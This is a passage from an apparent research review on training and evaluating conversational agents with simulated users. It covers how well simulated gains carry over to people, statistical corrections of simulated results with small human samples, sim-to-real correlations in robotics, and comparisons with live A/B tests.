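Many recent training studies include little or no evidence from people. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with one language model as the user and tested them mainly with another, GPT-4o. In a preliminary trial, five doctoral students played the user in two guessing games. The agents tended to do better with the students than in simulation, but the students sometimes gave hints, so this result is only weak evidence that the training worked.

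*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares assistants trained with different simulators by having Gemini 3.1 Pro grade their answers to *WildBench* requests. This is a stricter test than reusing the training simulator, because it uses requests from real users and a new judge. But the assistant only continues a fixed conversation, and nobody reacts to its reply.

*MIMESIS* builds simulators for training dialogue systems. Training the simulators on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour raised their score on the User-Sim Index by 6.3 points. This means they resembled people more closely, but the experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that a more convincing simulator won't necessarily train a better system.

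### What the gains that carried over have in common

The recent studies with substantial numbers of people involve writing and image descriptions. For agents that look up orders and change bookings, the evidence from people mostly predates 2020 and comes from much simpler systems, so it is less certain when gains from simulated training carry over to real users.

The strongest evidence is for training the simulator on real data, because Suh and colleagues changed only the simulator and people preferred the resulting system. But training on real messages changes a simulator's wording, variety and cooperativeness all at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. Real data also doesn't guarantee success. The learned simulators of 2019 imitated real conversations but produced worse systems than simulators with hand-written rules did, probably because the 1,310 conversations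 available contained too few examples of less common requests. The image experiment also shows that a simulator doesn't always need recorded conversations.

Moderate evidence supports varying what simulated users do. The comparison of six simulators supports this and includes human results, but the agenda-based and learned simulators differed in more than variety. The Amazon study varied the conversations directly but used transcripts. Suh and colleagues found that adding real opening messages and personas to the role-playing user raised the trained assistant's win rate on *WildBench* from 55.4 to 61.3 percent, but they did not check this gain with people. The evidence for varying only the wording is weaker.

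The evidence for realistic noise is even weaker. The Cambridge tourist system was trained with noise and did well with people, but a version trained without noise might have done well too. The other evidence comes from simulations and from text tests, such as the one in which training on artificial misspellings helped a model handle real ones. Results with the random user of 2007 and the impatient user of 2026 both suggest that making simulated users more difficult is not enough.

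Most of the successes used a reward close to what users want. The music player's reward came from drivers' ratings, and participants in the image study wanted almost exactly what the training had rewarded. Only *CollabLLM* compared rewards directly, and it did so in simulation, where looking ahead in the conversation worked better than scoring the immediate reply. A suitable reward is probably necessary, since training reinforces whatever is rewarded, but it isn't sufficient. Suh and colleagues used the same reward with both of their simulators, and people noticed an improvement from training with only one of them.

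## Checking a simulated result with a small number of human conversations

A developer who has run a thousand simulated conversations may be able to afford only a hundred human ones. If she chooses them well, she can use them to check whether a large simulated result holds and to correct a simulated average.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation and having people complete a smaller set of easier and harder tasks from every domain. It also recommends using separate human conversations to improve and to evaluate the simulator, and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions hold with people. A developer could follow these recommendations in six steps.

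1. State the claim before collecting any data. To check a success rate, people only need to try one system. To check a ranking or an improvement, they need to try every system or version in the comparison.
2. Draw tasks at random within each domain and difficulty level, and weight the results by how common each level is. Seshadri and colleagues drew equally from six levels, so their average doesn't estimate success on the full set of retail tasks. The runs used to sort tasks by difficulty should not also supply the simulated scores.
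3. Keep the systems, tasks, tools and scoring the same for people and simulated users, including any rules for discarding conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller also calculate success after removing failures caused by the user or the software, which raises the agent's rate with people from 61 to 75 percent. They warn that this compares separately selected samples, because different conversations drop out in each setting.
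4. Use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another, with different people and tasks, to check it. The researchers behind *ChatBench* (2025) trained their simulator on conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159.
5. Run several simulators to see whether the result depends on the choice of one. Agreement between them doesn't replace the human check.
6. Report the order of the systems with people next to the simulated order, with a margin of error for each difference.

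When simulated users also judge the systems, a developer can check their conversations and their judgements separately. *PRISM-X* (2026) has simulated users rank four chat models under two conditions, either after reading a real person's conversations with the models or after holding their own. If the rankings match people's only after the simulated users read real conversations, the problem is probably in the simulated conversations.

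Checking whether failures carry over from simulation to real conversations takes more data, because only failed conversations count. Kantharuban and Mueller compare types of agent error only on tasks where the agent failed with both the person and the simulated user, and was to blame both times. This left just 19 cases for one of the simulators.

### Correcting a simulated average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here the predictions are simulated outcomes and the measurements are human ones. Let s be 1 if a simulated conversation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let h be the same for a human conversation. The developer runs N tasks only in simulation and n further tasks both ways. The corrected estimate is

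(average of s over the N tasks) + (average of h − s over the n tasks).

Suppose simulated users have an average success rate of 0.75 on 1,000 tasks. On 100 further tasks, people succeed 12 percentage points less often than simulated users. The estimated success rate for people is then 0.75 − 0.12 = 0.63.

This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, as long as both sets of tasks are random samples from the same population. The simulated outcomes must also be independent of the human data used for the correction, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. If the developer had tuned the simulator on those 100 human conversations, the simulator would match them better than it matches other conversations, and the correction would be too small.

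A poor simulator does make the estimate less precise. Its standard error is

√[Var(h − s)/n + Var(s)/N],

where

Var(h − s) = Var(h) + Var(s) − 2ρ√[Var(h) × Var(s)]

and ρ is the correlation between human and simulated outcomes on the same task. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), which gives 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233 for people and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188 for simulated users. If ρ is 0.4, Var(h − s) is 0.233 + 0.188 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.209, or about 0.253. The standard error is then

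√(0.253/100 + 0.188/1,000) ≈ 0.052,

or 5.2 points. The 100 human results alone have a standard error of √(0.233/100), or 4.8 points, so adding 1,100 simulated conversations has made the estimate worse. If ρ is 0.7, Var(h − s) falls to 0.128 and the standard error to 3.8 points. In this example, the correction only helps if the correlation is above about 0.49. Below that, subtracting the simulated results adds more noise than it removes.

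Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by giving the simulated results a weight λ:

(average of h over the n tasks) + λ × (average of s over the N tasks − average of s over the n tasks).

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The best weight for an average is

λ = Cov(h, s) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(s)],

where Cov(h, s) is the covariance, ρ√[Var(h) × Var(s)]. The weight is therefore small when simulated outcomes say little about human ones. In the example it is 0.41 for a correlation of 0.4 and 0.71 for a correlation of 0.7. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

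| Correlation | Human results alone | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Suppose people succeed on 67 of the 100 paired tasks and simulated users on 79. Simulated users succeed on 75 percent of the other 1,000 tasks, so the paired tasks may be slightly easier than usual. The full correction subtracts this 4-point difference from the human rate and gives 63 percent. With a weight of 0.41, the developer subtracts 1.6 points and gets 65.4 percent.

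She has to estimate the weight from her own data, so the guarantee that it does no harm strictly applies only to large samples.

### How much human testing can simulation save?

With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var(h)/n × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)].

Even unlimited simulation can therefore replace at most a fraction ρ² of the human conversations, or 16 percent for a correlation of 0.4 and 49 percent for 0.7.

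A correlation of 0.7 is hard to reach in dialogue because the same task can succeed once and fail the next time. A perfect simulator would give every task the same chance of success as it has with people. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12, while the variance of a single outcome is 1/4. Single human and simulated outcomes would therefore correlate at only (1/12)/(1/4), or one third. Averaging many simulated conversations per task removes the random variation from the simulated results and raises the correlation to √(1/3), or about 0.58. Even this perfect simulator would reduce the number of human conversations needed by at most a third.

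Experiments with robots show savings of a similar size. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired 60 real attempts to pick up and place objects with simulated versions of the same attempts. For each real attempt, they averaged simulated attempts from 20 slightly different starting positions to reduce the effect of chance. The method saved more than 25 percent of the real trials when the paired scores correlated at 0.72, more than 20 percent when they correlated at 0.59, and none when they correlated at −0.05.

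Badithela and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a cautious method that stays valid in small samples. They also tried a related method that adjusts for the measured correlation but isn't guaranteed to stay valid in small samples. Its intervals could miss the true value more often as the researchers added simulations, so a developer with only a few dozen human conversations should be wary of a very narrow interval.

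### Telling two systems apart

Small differences between systems take far more than 100 conversations to confirm. Suppose two systems succeed with 60 and 65 percent of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none, each system needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

human conversations, or 2,940 in total.

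Testing both systems on the same tasks reduces this number. If each system gets its own random tasks, one may get easier tasks by chance. With shared tasks, difficulty affects both systems and largely cancels out of the difference. The sum in brackets, 0.4675, then falls by 2ρ × 0.234, where ρ is now the correlation between the two systems' outcomes on the same task. A correlation of one third reduces the requirement to about 980 conversations per system, and a correlation of one half reduces it to about 730. Different people should try the two systems on a given task, because someone who has already returned the water bottle will find it easier the second time.

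With 100 independent conversations per system, a developer can reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected 495 conversations with one agent. If they collected as many with a second agent, they could detect a difference of about 9 points, or somewhat less if the conversations were paired. A small human check can therefore confirm a very large lead or reveal a serious reversal, but it can't confirm a two-point improvement.

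The developer can correct a simulated lead in the same way as a simulated average. If A leads B by 8 points in simulation, and its lead on the paired tasks is 3 points smaller with people than with simulated users, the corrected lead is 5 points. This will probably save fewer human conversations than correcting a single system's score, because much of a simulator's accuracy comes from predicting which tasks are hard, and task difficulty cancels out when one system's results are subtracted from the other's.

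### The correlation between simulated and real scores

Finding out whether a simulator can be trusted with new systems requires testing it on many existing ones. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this for robot navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They scanned a room in 3D, built a copy in the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation models on the same routes in both. Their sim-versus-real correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the nine models' scores in simulation and their scores in the real room.

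With the settings of a 2019 competition, the coefficient was only 0.18 for success rates. All but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their success rates on the real robot varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the coefficient was 0.60, but simulation put nine of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. One cause was that simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, while the real robot stopped. The models had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts.

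Kadian and colleagues then varied whether robots could slide and how much random error their movements had. The best combination of settings raised the coefficient to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to five. These coefficients are probably too high, because the researchers used the same real runs to choose the settings and to calculate the final coefficients. With only nine models, the usual 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.844 is also wide, from about 0.41 to 0.97. The removal of sliding is more convincing than the coefficient because there was a physical reason for it.

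A dialogue version would need around nine agents of clearly different quality, each tested on the same tasks with both people and simulated users. If each agent handled all 165 τ-bench tasks once, this would take 1,485 human conversations, three times as many as Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected. Each human success rate would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. If the agents' true rates had a standard deviation of 4 points, a perfect simulator's correlation with the measured human rates would be about 0.72, compared with 0.93 if the standard deviation were 10 points. The developer would also have to choose the simulator's settings using some agents and tasks and calculate the correlation on others. Repeated trials would need new people, because a person remembers the last attempt, whereas researchers can return a robot to its starting point.

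Recent robotics papers sometimes report high correlations that don't measure how well simulation ranks systems. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general manipulation tasks, and 0.74 on all tasks, but these figures appear to compare tasks for a single model. On one task, placing glasses on a shelf, the model succeeded 70 percent of the time in reality and never in simulation. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compares the rankings of nine models and finds correlations between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the score.

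Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, accounts for how much a ranking error matters. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses it alongside Pearson's correlation. Each system is compared with the systems that simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, and the largest real gap in performance is recorded. The measure is the average of these gaps over all systems. For the five tourist-information systems that Takanobu and colleagues tested with crowd workers, the gaps are 13 points for two systems, 4 for two others and 0 for the winner, so the average is 6.8 points. Unlike a rank correlation, this measure hardly changes when two nearly equal systems swap places.

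*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also compares which kinds of disturbance cause robots to fail in simulation and in the real world. A dialogue version could compare how typos, changed dates and missing details affect success rates with simulated and human users.

### Comparisons with live A/B tests

Companies with many users can check their predictions in A/B tests, which randomly assign real users to the current version of a product or a new one. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared offline scores with the results of 27 A/B tests on a conversational assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, and used it to score each version's replies to 4,832 fixed prompts from past conversations. They then used a formula that combined this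 score with three other facts known before the test to predict the change in users' engagement over seven days.

The main test covers 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula. It predicted a clear change in 75 comparisons and was right in 58. The live tests found a clear change in 68. The F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed changes, is

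2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1 percent.

The classifier's score alone reached 34.3 percent and predicted the wrong direction in 31 comparisons, while the formula never did.

Most of this improvement comes from whether the new version's model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one, which the developers knew without any testing. In the 35 comparisons between tiers, the classifier alone got the direction wrong 31 times, and the formula raised F1 from 3.0 to 97.1 percent. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, F1 rose only from 63.0 to 66.7 percent, which could be chance. Meta uses the method mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts, which are often within the same tier.

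Li and colleagues tested simulated users in a separate study of 130 comparisons, not in their main test. After the assistant answered the fixed prompt, a simulated user continued the conversation. Three simulated turns raised F1 from 68.2 to 81.9 percent, while eight turns gave only 76.2 percent. For the same amount of scoring, continuing 250 conversations for three turns gave a higher F1 than scoring 1,000 single replies. However, the researchers chose the best lengths on the same data. In a broader set of 218 comparisons, three turns added 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so the benefit of simulated users is still uncertain.

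Engagement is also a poor measure of task success. A customer may come back within six hours because the assistant was helpful or because the refund never arrived. Li and colleagues therefore use the score to decide which versions to test on real users, and rely on live experiments and human review to decide whether to release a version.

The relationship between offline scores and live results can also change as a product develops. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores for a programming assistant with live A/B tests in two phases of development. An automatic grader's assessment of undesirable suggestions corresponded to changes in how often programmers dismissed them. But the relationship between how often a model made no edit and one of the live measures reversed between the two phases.

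Online shops have tested simulated users directly against A/B results, though these users mostly browse and click. *UserArena* (2026) gave 10,000 simulated shoppers the same two product rankings that a real shop had compared. The best simulator reproduced 71 percent of the real change in click-through rate. Five others reproduced between 0.4 and 30 percent, and two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated it. A developer could have used most of these simulators to tell which ranking was better, but not whether the improvement was worth the cost of switching. The test covered only one pair of rankings, so even the agreement on direction could be luck.

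*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) tests its simulator against 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, and the simulator's results correlated with the real ones more closely than the alternatives' did. However, the correlation seems to compare the number of pages people visited, not the difference between the strategies in each experiment. A simulator could do well on that measure by predicting which groups of users browse a lot. *SimGym* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of shops where a new design moves the add-to-cart rate in the same direction for simulated and real shoppers. A later *SimGym* (2026) paper excludes shops where promotions, price changes or new products could have caused the change among real shoppers, since a simulator that sees only the new design could not predict those effects.
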